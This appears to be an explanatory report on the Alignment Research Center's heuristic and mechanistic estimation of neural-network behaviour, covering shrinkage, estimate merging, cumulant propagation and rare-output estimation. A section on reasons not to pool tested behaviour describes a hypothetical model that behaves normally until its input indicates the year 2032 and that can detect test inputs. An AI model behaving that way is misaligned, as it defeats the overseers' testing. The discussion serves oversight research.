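Researchers at the Alignment Research Center developed these ideas and hope to apply them to neural networks. A network is a long formula with known weights, but people usually study its behaviour by running it on sample inputs. If it does something disastrous on one input in a billion, they would need about a billion samples to expect to see it once. Formal proofs about large networks seem infeasible, and searching a network for human-readable concepts works only if it contains them. A heuristic argument would not have to be certain or understandable to people.

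### Reliability without sampling error

A heuristic estimate has no sampling error, unlike a small county's cancer rate, because repeating the calculation gives the same number. Its error comes from the structure it ignores. For a single fixed quantity, that error is one unknown number with no variance, so the formula for the weight w, which requires a variance, can't be applied.

Christiano and colleagues start from the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A Bayesian who expected to raise an estimate later would raise it now. Similarly, when an estimator has been given only some of the arguments, its current estimate should equal its prediction of its later estimate, on average. For example, before it is given the proof about √101, its best prediction of its estimate afterwards should be 90.

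This condition is hard to use because it concerns the estimator's estimates of its own output. An estimator might satisfy it with a special rule for recognising questions about its own output, and the condition is little help to someone who doesn't yet have an estimator to examine.

They instead choose a probability distribution over similar problems and require the errors to be unpredictable on average over it. This gives "reliability" a meaning again. If we treat the digits as uniform random draws, each has a variance of 8.25. The expected squared error of the first estimate is then 20 × 8.25, or 165, and each proof lowers it by 8.25. A typical error before any proofs would be about 13, and the actual error was 12.

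### Self-accuracy as shrinkage

Let Y be the true value, f the estimate, and E an average over the chosen distribution of problems. Christiano and colleagues call f accurate with respect to a quantity X if

E[(Y − f)·X] = 0

They adapt the idea from the fairness research that also produced multicalibration. If X is the constant 1, the condition means that f is right on average. If X is f itself, it becomes self-accuracy:

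E[(Y − f)·f] = 0

An estimate f of a quantity Y is self-accurate if multiplying it by a constant can't reduce its expected squared error. The expected squared error of c·f is a quadratic function of c with its minimum at c = E[Yf]/E[f²], so f is self-accurate exactly when E[Yf] = E[f²].

For a noisy estimate, self-accuracy requires shrinkage. Suppose Y has mean zero and variance τ² over the distribution, and an estimate X equals Y plus independent noise e with variance s². Using X unchanged gives

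E[(Y − X)·X] = E[−e·(Y + e)] = −s²

so X isn't self-accurate. If we try f = c·X instead, the condition becomes

c·(τ² − c·(τ² + s²)) = 0

Apart from c = 0, the only solution is c = τ²/(τ² + s²). This is the weight w from the two-level model, with s² in place of σ²/n. If Y has mean μ and we also require f to be right on average, the result is the usual weighted average, w·X + (1 − w)·μ.

Self-accuracy also implies that E[Y²] = E[f²] + E[(Y − f)²], so a self-accurate estimate has a smaller average square than the quantity it estimates. The raw measurements in Stein's problem are not self-accurate, because their squares are larger on average than those of the true values.

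However, self-accuracy is a weak requirement, since always guessing zero satisfies it. Christiano and colleagues also consider the expression 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate 3c₂ is self-accurate and right on average, although it ignores c₁. Checking self-accuracy detects estimates on the wrong scale, but detecting that this estimate omits c₁ requires checking its accuracy with respect to c₁ as well.

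### Merging by least squares

A merge is a single estimate formed from several heuristic estimates of the same quantity. The simplest kind is a weighted sum with weights that minimise the expected squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight β_i to zero gives one equation for each estimate:

E[(Y − Σ_j β_j f_j)·f_i] = 0

The merge is therefore accurate with respect to every estimate in it. Because it is a weighted sum of those estimates, it is also self-accurate. Bühlmann's credibility formula is the special case in which the two estimates are a constant and a risk's own average.

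In the two-level model, both weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Least-squares weights can fall outside that range and need not add up to 1, because heuristic estimates often share information.

Christiano and colleagues study this with the permanent of a square matrix. To calculate a permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products over all possible choices. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is

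Y = ad + bc

A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 quintillion such products, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all large matrices.

The presumption of independence gives three estimates. The row-sum estimate R ignores the rule that the entries must come from different columns, while the column-sum estimate C ignores the rule about rows. The matrix-sum estimate ignores both rules. For 2 × 2 matrices, they are

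R = ½(a + b)(c + d)

C = ½(a + c)(b + d)

M = ⅛(a + b + c + d)² − ½

Subtracting ½ gives M an average of zero when the entries are independent standard normal numbers, as they are in the paper. M is coarser than R because it depends only on the total of the entries, which the two row sums determine.

The weights and errors below were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas. For example, R is half the sum of four products, ac, ad, bc and bd, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, so E[R²] = ¼ × 4 = 1. Two of the four products also appear in Y, so E[YR] = ½ × 2 = 1.

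| Estimates available | Best weighted sum | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess zero) | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix sum | M | 1.5 |
| Row sums | R | 1 |
| Row sums and matrix sum | R + 0·M | 1 |
| Row sums and column sums | ⅔R + ⅔C | ⅔ |
| All three | R + C − M | ½ |

The weight on the coarse estimate M changes from 1 to 0 to −1, depending on which other estimates are available. The weight of −1 corrects for double counting. We can start from M, improve it by R − M to allow for the rule about rows, and then improve it by C − M to allow for the rule about columns. The result is

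M + (R − M) + (C − M) = R + C − M

The three terms on the left are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ½, so each reduces the expected squared error by ½. Adding R and C alone would count M twice. Without M, the best correction is to multiply both by two-thirds, which removes only some of the double counting.

The example helps explain the weights, but it doesn't show that these estimates work well for large matrices. For an n × n matrix with normal entries, the row-sum estimate removes a share n!/nⁿ of the squared error from guessing zero. That share is 50 per cent for n = 2, 4 per cent for n = 5 and 0.04 per cent for n = 10.

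### When the coarser estimate gets no weight

The weight on M beside R is zero because R is the conditional expectation of Y given the contents of each row but not their order. This holds whenever the entries are independent draws from one distribution, since all orderings within the rows are then equally likely. For a 2 × 2 matrix, half of these orderings have the permanent ad + bc and the other half have ac + bd, and the average is R.

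M depends only on the contents of the rows. Among matrices with the same row contents, M is therefore constant, and the average of (Y − R)·M is M times the average of Y − R, which is zero. Averaging over all possible row contents gives

E[(Y − R)·M] = 0

Adding any multiple of M to R would therefore increase the expected error. The general result, which Christiano and colleagues call the projection law, is that the error of a conditional expectation is uncorrelated with anything one could calculate from the information it is conditioned on.

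Here the narrowest-class rule is exactly right. R corresponds to the true rate in a narrow class rather than a rate estimated from twelve records, so shrinkage would add bias without reducing noise. But this result holds only if R is the correct average given its information, and that information includes everything M uses.

The first requirement fails if the finer estimate contains an error of its own. Suppose a shortcut in the calculation adds independent noise with variance s² to R. Least squares then gives the noisy row-sum estimate a weight of

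½/(½ + s²)

and gives M the rest. This is the shrinkage formula again. The average squared gap between R and M, which is ½, takes the place of the between-class variance τ². If s² is also ½, the two estimates get equal weight. Each alone would have an expected squared error of 1.5, and the blend has an error of 1.25.

The first requirement also depends on the distribution of problems. If large entries tended to lie on the diagonal, some orders within a row would be more likely than others, and R would no longer be the right average. M might then deserve some weight.

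The second requirement fails for estimates that use different information. The contents of the rows don't determine the column sums, so C should get weight alongside R even though neither is finer than the other. Reichenbach's man of forty with tuberculosis is a similar case, since his two classes overlap. Here, however, least squares gives definite weights, because the distribution of matrices determines how much the estimates overlap.

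### What exact weights cost

The least-squares equations require the average product of every pair of estimates. These averages are easy to calculate for small matrices, but Christiano and colleagues found a simple problem in which they are extremely hard to compute.

The problem is to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. A theorem from 1918 lets one calculate this average by dividing the variables into pairs, multiplying the covariances of the pairs, and adding up these products over all possible pairings. Four variables have three pairings, while twenty have about 655 million. A heuristic estimate adds up only some of the products. If the chosen pairings have a regular structure, a computer can quickly add up even an enormous number of products.

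Christiano and colleagues average over problems in which the covariances between different variables are independent standard normal numbers. Each term then has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The average product of two estimates is therefore the number of terms they share. If one estimate has s terms, the other has t, and o terms are in both, solving the equations gives the weights

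t(s − o)/(st − o²) and s(t − o)/(st − o²)

If the second estimate includes every term of the first, then o = s, so the first gets a weight of 0 and the second gets a weight of 1, as with M and R. If each estimate has 1,000 terms and they share 500, both get a weight of two-thirds.

Finding the weights requires counting the shared terms. Christiano and colleagues prove that this can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. They conjecture that more complicated ways of merging the estimates would not avoid the difficulty.

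One can often approximate the count by drawing random pairings from one estimate and checking how many also belong to the other. This works well if the estimates differ enough, but it can take an enormous number of draws if some of them are nearly redundant. How one divides the weight between just two nearly identical estimates hardly matters, but with many, the best weights can be very large and have opposite signs, so small errors in the counts can matter more.

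Ridge regression limits this problem by adding a penalty for large weights, which is itself a form of shrinkage. Christiano and colleagues believe it would make the merge approximately accurate with respect to each estimate in a reasonable amount of time, however similar the estimates are. But they don't expect the merge to be self-accurate in general, so rescaling alone might still improve it.

### Negative estimates for positive matrices

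A matrix whose entries are all positive has a positive permanent, but the least-squares merge can still be negative. For the matrix with rows (4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), R and C both equal the permanent, 0.41, but M is 1.81, so R + C − M is −0.99. Merging two correct estimates with a poor one has produced an estimate that is worse than either correct one and has the wrong sign.

This doesn't contradict the claim that the weights are best, because they are best on average over all matrices with normal entries. Only one in sixteen of the 2 × 2 matrices has four positive entries, and a 10 × 10 matrix would almost never have only positive ones, so the weights mostly reflect matrices unlike this one.

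One could add a rule that returns some fixed positive number whenever all the entries are positive. Christiano and colleagues reject this as artificial, because it ignores all three estimates. For matrices without negative entries, they suggest a more natural merge,

R·C/M₀

where M₀ is the matrix-sum estimate before subtracting ½. The merge multiplies M₀ by a correction R/M₀ for the rule about rows and a correction C/M₀ for the rule about columns. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), R is 10.5, C is 12 and M₀ is 12.5. The merge gives 10.08, and the true permanent is 10. On the logarithmic scale, its weights on the three estimates are 1, 1 and −1, the same as in the additive merge for 2 × 2 matrices.

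The multiplicative merge is never negative for such matrices, but it can still be inaccurate. For the matrix that gave −0.99, it gives 0.07 instead of 0.41. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which it is right on average, and it isn't self-accurate either. They conclude that accuracy over a distribution is probably not the right way to formalise unpredictable errors. They think the greatest weakness of this approach may be that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary.

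The negative estimates seem to result partly from that choice. Someone who knows that all the entries are positive has little reason to use weights fitted to matrices with half their entries negative. But positive matrices can be distributed in many ways, and each distribution would give its own weights. So the analyst has to choose a reference class of problems, just as the insurer had to choose a pool of cars. Christiano and colleagues would prefer an estimator that needs no such distribution, but they have not found one.

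A merged estimate also depends on how the arguments were chosen. Suppose an argument calculates all the positive terms in a long sum and none of the negative ones. Each step is correct, but the estimate may be far too high. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect this or whether a separate measure of quality should penalise such arguments. Choosing terms this way resembles choosing a shrinkage target after seeing the data, and weights based on typical problems would not protect against it, because they assume that the choice of terms has nothing to do with their signs.

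### Cumulant propagation in random networks

Networks with random weights are a better-defined population, because the researcher chooses the distribution of the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares coarser and finer estimates for such networks.

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to each result. In the main experiments, that function replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues used layers of n units, where n is the network's width, and drew the weights independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. They wanted to use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over standard normal inputs.

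Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the units' values through the network without running it on any sample inputs. It summarises the distribution with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order describe departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

The calculation starts with the known distribution of the inputs. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants according to an exact formula. The nonlinear step is harder because each new cumulant depends on infinitely many old ones. The method keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops most of the rest. This works in wide networks because each unit sums many weighted inputs, which makes its distribution nearly normal and the higher cumulants small.

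Raising K gives a finer estimate. The table shows how the mean squared error falls with width in wide networks, and roughly how many arithmetic operations the estimate takes for a network of width 256 with four hidden layers. The operation counts use the largest terms in the paper's formulas for the most efficient version at each order.

| Order K | Main quantities tracked | Mean squared error | Operations |
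|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the average variance | proportional to 1/n | 1 million |
| 2 | Means and all covariances | proportional to 1/n² | 500 million |
| 3 | Third-order cumulants as well | proportional to 1/n³ | 11 billion |
| 4 | Fourth-order cumulants as well | proportional to 1/n⁴ | 2 trillion |

Sampling N inputs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the most efficient version of their method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial functions in the nonlinear step, but the main experiments used a non-polynomial function.

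For networks of width 256, the more efficient versions had about a thousandth of the error of sampling when there were two hidden layers and both methods used the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth of the error. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. When compared by running time instead, the method still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller, largely because parts of the code were inefficient.

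In narrow networks, the finer estimate can be worse than the coarser one. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the order K sometimes increased the error, especially in networks with many layers. They conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and the constant depends on K. At width 256 with four layers, L/n is 1/64, so each further order should reduce the error greatly unless the constants grow very fast. At width 16 with twelve layers, L/n is 3/4, and a growing constant could easily outweigh the gain.

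The projection law doesn't rule this out, because the estimate of order K is an approximation that drops the remaining terms, not a conditional expectation given the cumulants it tracks. If the dropped terms are large, keeping a few more of them may not bring the estimate closer to the true value.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version without two of their refinements, which treat the variances of single units separately from the covariances between different units. In a wide network, the covariances are typically small but the variances are not, so a shortened formula that works well for covariances can be badly wrong for variances. Without the refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider, whatever the order, so tracking more structure did not compensate for a large error in a coarser part of the calculation.

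They treat K as a setting and compare the orders without merging them. Merging would gain very little in wide networks. If the errors at orders 2 and 3 were uncorrelated and exactly 1/n² and 1/n³, the best weight on the coarser estimate would be 1/(n + 1), or 0.4 per cent at width 256, and merging would reduce the error by only the same percentage. Merging could help much more in a narrow network where the two orders have similar errors. One could find the weights by measuring the errors in many random networks of the same shape.

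The method also worked well for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. For probabilities of about two in a million, the third-order estimate had a relative error below 30 per cent, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling with that many operations did worse than guessing zero. For events about a hundred times rarer, none of the methods did much better than guessing zero.

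They also used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They point out that the estimate from cumulants is biased but has no variance, while sampling gives an unbiased estimate with random error. Over the many steps of ordinary training, independent sampling errors can partly cancel, but a bias in the same direction at every step doesn't. The method may also have been less efficient because training changes the weights, and the guarantees apply only to random networks.

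### The population of a trained network

The results for random networks are averages over independent normal weights. A trained network isn't a typical draw from that distribution, because training selects its weights for good performance. An estimator could therefore have a very small average error over random networks but a large error for every network that anyone uses.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. The estimator would need a description of the structured part and could then treat the rest as it treats a random network. This resembles adding course length to the eight schools model, except that nobody yet knows in general which features of a trained network to account for or how to describe them.

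The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a fuller answer in an essay by one of its researchers, who says he isn't speaking for the whole organisation. ARC wants estimates based on how a network works, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The essay proposes treating an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution, an idea based on the mathematical concept of sophistication. A string of random digits has no short complete description, but calling it random describes everything important about it. The sophistication of an object is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the object, where the details needed to pick it out from the set look random.

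On this view, the right population for a trained network is a set of networks that share its structure and differ only in details that look random. This gives a reason to stop narrowing the class before it contains only one network. The view resembles Cheng's proposal to choose a reference class by model selection, because under both, a more detailed description is justified only if the added detail explains something. But it is much harder to apply, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every object. A practical version has to be restricted to a limited set of programs, and different restrictions might lead to different populations.

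A network's structure may also be hard to find in its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If someone disguised a network in this way, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it appears. According to the essay, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

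The essay's example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, suggests a more literal population. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the finished network. Running the same program with other seeds would produce other networks, and AlphaZero is one draw from that population. A researcher could train hundreds of small networks this way, measure the errors of coarser and finer estimates, and fit the least-squares weights. For the largest models this would be expensive, because each draw requires a complete training run. The weights would also be best only on average over seeds, so they could be poor for a network whose training had produced an unusual and dangerous structure.

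## Whether a network's unseen behaviour may be pooled with its observed behaviour

An insurer that pools car models uses the records of some drivers to estimate the risk of others it has no records for. AI developers do something similar when they run a neural network on a thousand inputs and use its average score to estimate how it would score on millions of others. ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour without ever extrapolating from tested inputs to untested ones.

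### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if the analyst never assumes that behaviour she hasn't observed resembles behaviour she has. This is the working definition in ARC's essay, and ARC has no formal one. If a network makes few errors on 100 random inputs, she may not conclude that it makes few errors on average. The rule also applies to the network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, she may not conclude that they are correlated in general.

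The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an extreme case in *Competing with sampling*. A network takes n bits as input, so it has 2ⁿ possible inputs. The analyst has only a rough argument, which puts the network's average output at 0. The analyst then runs it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 observed outputs don't change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. ARC believes that if a network always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, but the mechanistic estimate is not allowed to rise to 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

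In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes the difference between sampling and mechanistic analysis as the difference between induction and deduction. Someone who samples sees a large output and infers that its cause also applies to other inputs, without identifying that cause. A mechanistic analyst may generalise from one input to another only after identifying the cause. She may still choose inputs to examine at random, as long as she doesn't assume that the others are similar.

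### The matching sampling principle

Forbidding induction would be a poor choice if it made estimates worse. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that it need not. In the Alignment Research Center's main version, a network with weights θ has an input in two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of θ has an explanation about as long as θ or shorter, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator

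- takes about as much time as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor;
- has a mean squared error, averaged over random contexts, of at most ε² times the average variance of the output;
- is mechanistic.

The limit on the error is σ²/n with n = 1/ε², which is the error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The explanation is a string of data for the estimator to use. With only one average to estimate, the explanation could just contain the answer. The context prevents this, because a short explanation can't contain the answers for a huge number of contexts.

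ARC's intuition is that an average has its value either because of structure, which an explanation can describe, or by chance, in which case an estimator can find the value by checking cases. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A rough argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, the explanation can include this fact, and checking 1,024 inputs then gives the exact average.

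With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the 1,024 cases and count each of the rest as 0.5. If the outputs are distributed like coin flips, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because this gain is modest, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. It expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

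So far, the evidence comes mainly from random problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all k random planes through the origin. Treating the k conditions as independent gives 2⁻ᵏ. ARC's algorithm improves on this estimate by taking the planes one at a time and keeping a polynomial that approximates the set of points meeting every condition so far. ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and that a generalised version works for permanents of matrices with random ±1 entries. Cumulant propagation extends the evidence to wide random networks.

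Trained networks are a harder case. In October 2025, Hilton said that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. By late September 2026, ARC's list of posts also included work on averages of random products and a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, but the post summaries included no such result for transformers. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director plans to spend the next six months mainly on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

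### The Liouville function

ARC's essay illustrates the difference with a problem from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the first N = 2³⁰ (about a billion) whole numbers.

Suppose the analyst calculates λ for m of these N numbers. If she samples, she divides the sum of the m values by m. For a mechanistic estimate, she assumes that λ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so her estimate is zero before she calculates anything. Calculating λ for one number doesn't change her estimate for the others, so she divides the same sum by N.

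With 10,000 random values, the sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.01. If λ behaves like a billion independent coin flips, its true average is about 0.00003 from zero. The mechanistic estimate's typical error is therefore about 300 times smaller, but almost all of the improvement comes from guessing zero rather than from the 10,000 calculations.

The assumptions here are unusually good. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero. The essay says the lack of correlation is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, that hypothesis implies only that the sum of the values stays about as small as a sum of independent signs would. The values can't be fully independent, since λ(6) equals λ(2) × λ(3). An estimator could use this relation to get more values without factoring more numbers.

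### One model for both estimates

Sampling and the mechanistic estimate are the two limits of one hierarchical model. ARC's essay doesn't contain the following derivation, which applies the two-level model to a finite list of values. Let each value be

y_i = θ + e_i

where θ is a component shared by the whole list, with mean zero and variance τ², and the e_i are independent with variance σ². The analyst observes m of the N values, and their mean is ȳ. She knows these m values exactly. For each of the others, her best estimate is the posterior mean of θ, which is wȳ. The estimate for the whole list is therefore

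(m/N)·ȳ + (1 − m/N)·w·ȳ, where w = m/(m + σ²/τ²)

If τ² is zero, the values share nothing, w is zero, and the estimate is the observed sum divided by N, which is the mechanistic answer. As τ² grows without limit, w approaches 1 and the estimate approaches ȳ, the sampling answer.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the analyst has checked 100 values, of which 60 are 1 and 40 are −1, so ȳ is 0.2. The mechanistic estimate is 0.02 and the sampling estimate is 0.2. Suppose also that σ²/τ² is 100, which for values of 1 and −1 means that the averages of such lists typically lie about 0.1 from zero. Then w is one half and the shrinkage estimate is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.11.

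The next table shows how far each estimate typically misses if the analyst checks 100 of 1,000 values and θ has a fixed value.

| Shared component θ | Mechanistic (w = 0) | Partial pooling (w = ½) | Sampling (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The sampling estimate's error hardly depends on θ. The mechanistic estimate is three times as accurate as sampling when nothing is shared, but a third as accurate when θ is 0.3.

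It would be strange to believe that τ² is zero. In the example where all 100 inputs gave 1, a coin-flip network would produce that result with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. A Bayesian who gave even a tiny probability to shared structure would conclude that the network has some. ARC would agree, since it holds that any result so far from a heuristic estimate must have a structural reason. Setting τ² to zero therefore makes more sense as a rule about what evidence may enter the estimate. Under this rule, the 100 outputs are a reason to look for an explanation, but they can't be used in the estimate in place of one.

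### Reasons not to pool

ARC's essay justifies the rule on the grounds that training has heavily optimised the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to us, and quite possibly to fool us. In Hilton's example, a model behaves normally unless its input indicates that the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles to simulate 2032, but a capable model might detect other inconsistencies. The tested inputs and the later ones would then not be exchangeable, because the model's behaviour depends on the difference between them.

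Samples also contain almost no information about very rare failures. Suppose a network has no failures in 100,000 tests. This would happen about nine times in ten if its failure rate were one in a million, and almost always if the rate were one in a trillion. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate would be about one in 100,000 either way. Any lower estimate would have to come from the prior, so pooling observed and unobserved cases can't distinguish the two rates.

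Knowledge of structure can help here. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while the Center puts the number needed to estimate the three conditions separately at roughly three million. Estimating the product accurately would take more, perhaps 100 million, but that is still ten billion times fewer than direct observation. This procedure isn't strictly mechanistic, because it estimates each condition from samples and uses structure only to combine the estimates.

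### What random sampling guarantees

Random sampling weakens the argument from deception. If testers draw inputs at random from the distribution the network will receive in use, the draw makes the tested and untested inputs exchangeable. The sample average is then an unbiased estimate of the average in use, however training shaped the weights. A network that fails on one in ten of these inputs will fail on about one in ten of the tests, even if training selected it for looking good.

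The worry about deception therefore applies when a network's inputs in use differ from its test inputs, as in the 2032 example, or when failures are too rare to appear in tests. It doesn't show that sampling is unreliable for common behaviour on a known distribution. *Competing with sampling* accepts that random samples are usually representative, and defends the rule mainly by its expected benefits. If a mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on every network, ARC expects it to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

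An estimator with a wrong independence assumption can do worse than sampling, as it does when θ is 0.3. ARC's essay says that the Liouville estimator could perform terribly if its assumptions were false, but that there would then be some argument that could correct it. That correction helps only if someone finds it. An analyst who samples can calculate a standard error from her data, but there is no comparable measure of the error from unknown structure.

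A developer who has to decide today whether a chatbot gives wrong answers too often should sample its answers. Refusing to pool a network's unseen behaviour with its observed behaviour makes more sense as a requirement for a research programme, because an estimator that could always fall back on samples would leave the network's structure unexplained.

### Samples of the input data

ARC accepts using samples to learn about the inputs a network receives. Nobody could calculate from the weights how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships, so someone has to measure it. The essay argues that this is safe because, barring deliberate data poisoning, nobody has optimised the data-generating process to fool us.

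In the essay's simplest case, the inputs come from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. One method runs T sampled inputs through the network and averages the outputs. The second uses the same inputs to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output over the normal distribution with that mean. The mean squared error of both methods shrinks like 1/T, but the second method has a smaller constant.

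Estimating the input distribution first can be much more accurate when an output is rare. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the network returns 1 only for those more than three standard deviations above the true mean, which happens 0.135 per cent of the time. With 1,000 samples, the average of the outputs is typically wrong by about 86 per cent of the true frequency. Estimating the mean and calculating the frequency from it reduces the typical error to about 10 per cent, because every sampled input helps to estimate the mean, while only one or two would produce a 1.

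This gain depends on the inputs being normally distributed. If their distribution has a heavier tail, the calculation will underestimate how likely extreme inputs are, however many samples the analyst has. So learning about inputs is a form of pooling with its own assumptions.

Data and model are also harder to separate when another trained network generates the inputs. *Competing with sampling* suggests treating the generator and the network that receives its output as one larger network. The combined network's only input is the generator's random seed, but the analyst then has to explain the generator too.

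### Correcting a heuristic estimate with samples

Someone who doesn't accept ARC's rule can combine a heuristic estimate with samples. Let f(x) be the network's output and h(x) a simpler approximation whose average H can be calculated mechanistically. Run the network on m random inputs and let r̄ be the average of the residuals f(x) − h(x). A hybrid estimate is

H + c·r̄

With c = 0, this is the heuristic estimate. With c = 1, it is unbiased, because the average residual estimates exactly what H misses. The weight that minimises the expected squared error follows from the two-level model:

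c = B²/(B² + s²/m)

Here B² is the expected squared error of H over some population of networks, and s² is the variance of the residuals. Li and Ignatiadis's prediction-powered shrinkage similarly combines a correction with shrinkage.

Suppose the heuristic estimate H is 0.30 and typically misses by 0.05, and 100 residuals have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then B² and s²/m are both 0.0025, c is one half, and the combined estimate is 0.33. Its expected squared error is 0.00125, half that of H alone or of H with the full correction. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 outputs would have an expected squared error of 0.01.

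The formula gives samples almost no weight when the event is rare. If the heuristic estimate of a failure rate is one in a million and is typically off by about that much, 10,000 tests get a weight of about 1 per cent, so seeing no failures in them barely changes the estimate.

B² is hard to find because, like the weights in a merge, it depends on which population of networks the researcher chooses. ARC's rule also excludes the hybrid whenever c is above zero, because the hybrid then assumes that unseen residuals resemble observed ones. The rule still allows the researcher to treat a large average residual as a warning that H omits some structure.

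### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimates based on samples with estimates that assume some independence. (This is Gabriel Wu, not Wilson Wu, who led the work on cumulant propagation.) They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. For each combination of model and input type, they chose up to 256 target tokens and estimated how often the model would rank each one as the most likely next token.

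The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs per combination but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They sample mostly from inputs that make the target more likely, then reweight the results to correct for how rare those inputs are. One method changes the probability of each input token separately. The other changes tokens one at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly make the target more likely.

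Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the network's internal values just before the final step for each sampled input. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It assumes the two parts are independent, so it combines every first part with every second part and calculates the share of combinations that would produce the target. This turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. If both parts contribute equally, detecting an event with probability p takes roughly 1/√p samples instead of 1/p.

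This method is also a hybrid. It pools observed and unobserved behaviour within each part, but it assumes the parts are independent instead of using samples to estimate how they occur together.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

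| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the target's margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens changed separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling had lower average losses than quadratic logit decomposition at every size. When Wu and Hilton gave the decomposition many more samples, it improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling. They attribute this to a poor independence assumption. Two uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, for example if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs, and more samples don't correct the mistake of treating them as independent.

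Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples, because some searches are hopeless. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Importance sampling would fail to estimate the probability of a chosen hash, because it would need to find inputs that produce it. But one can easily estimate that probability by treating the output as random.

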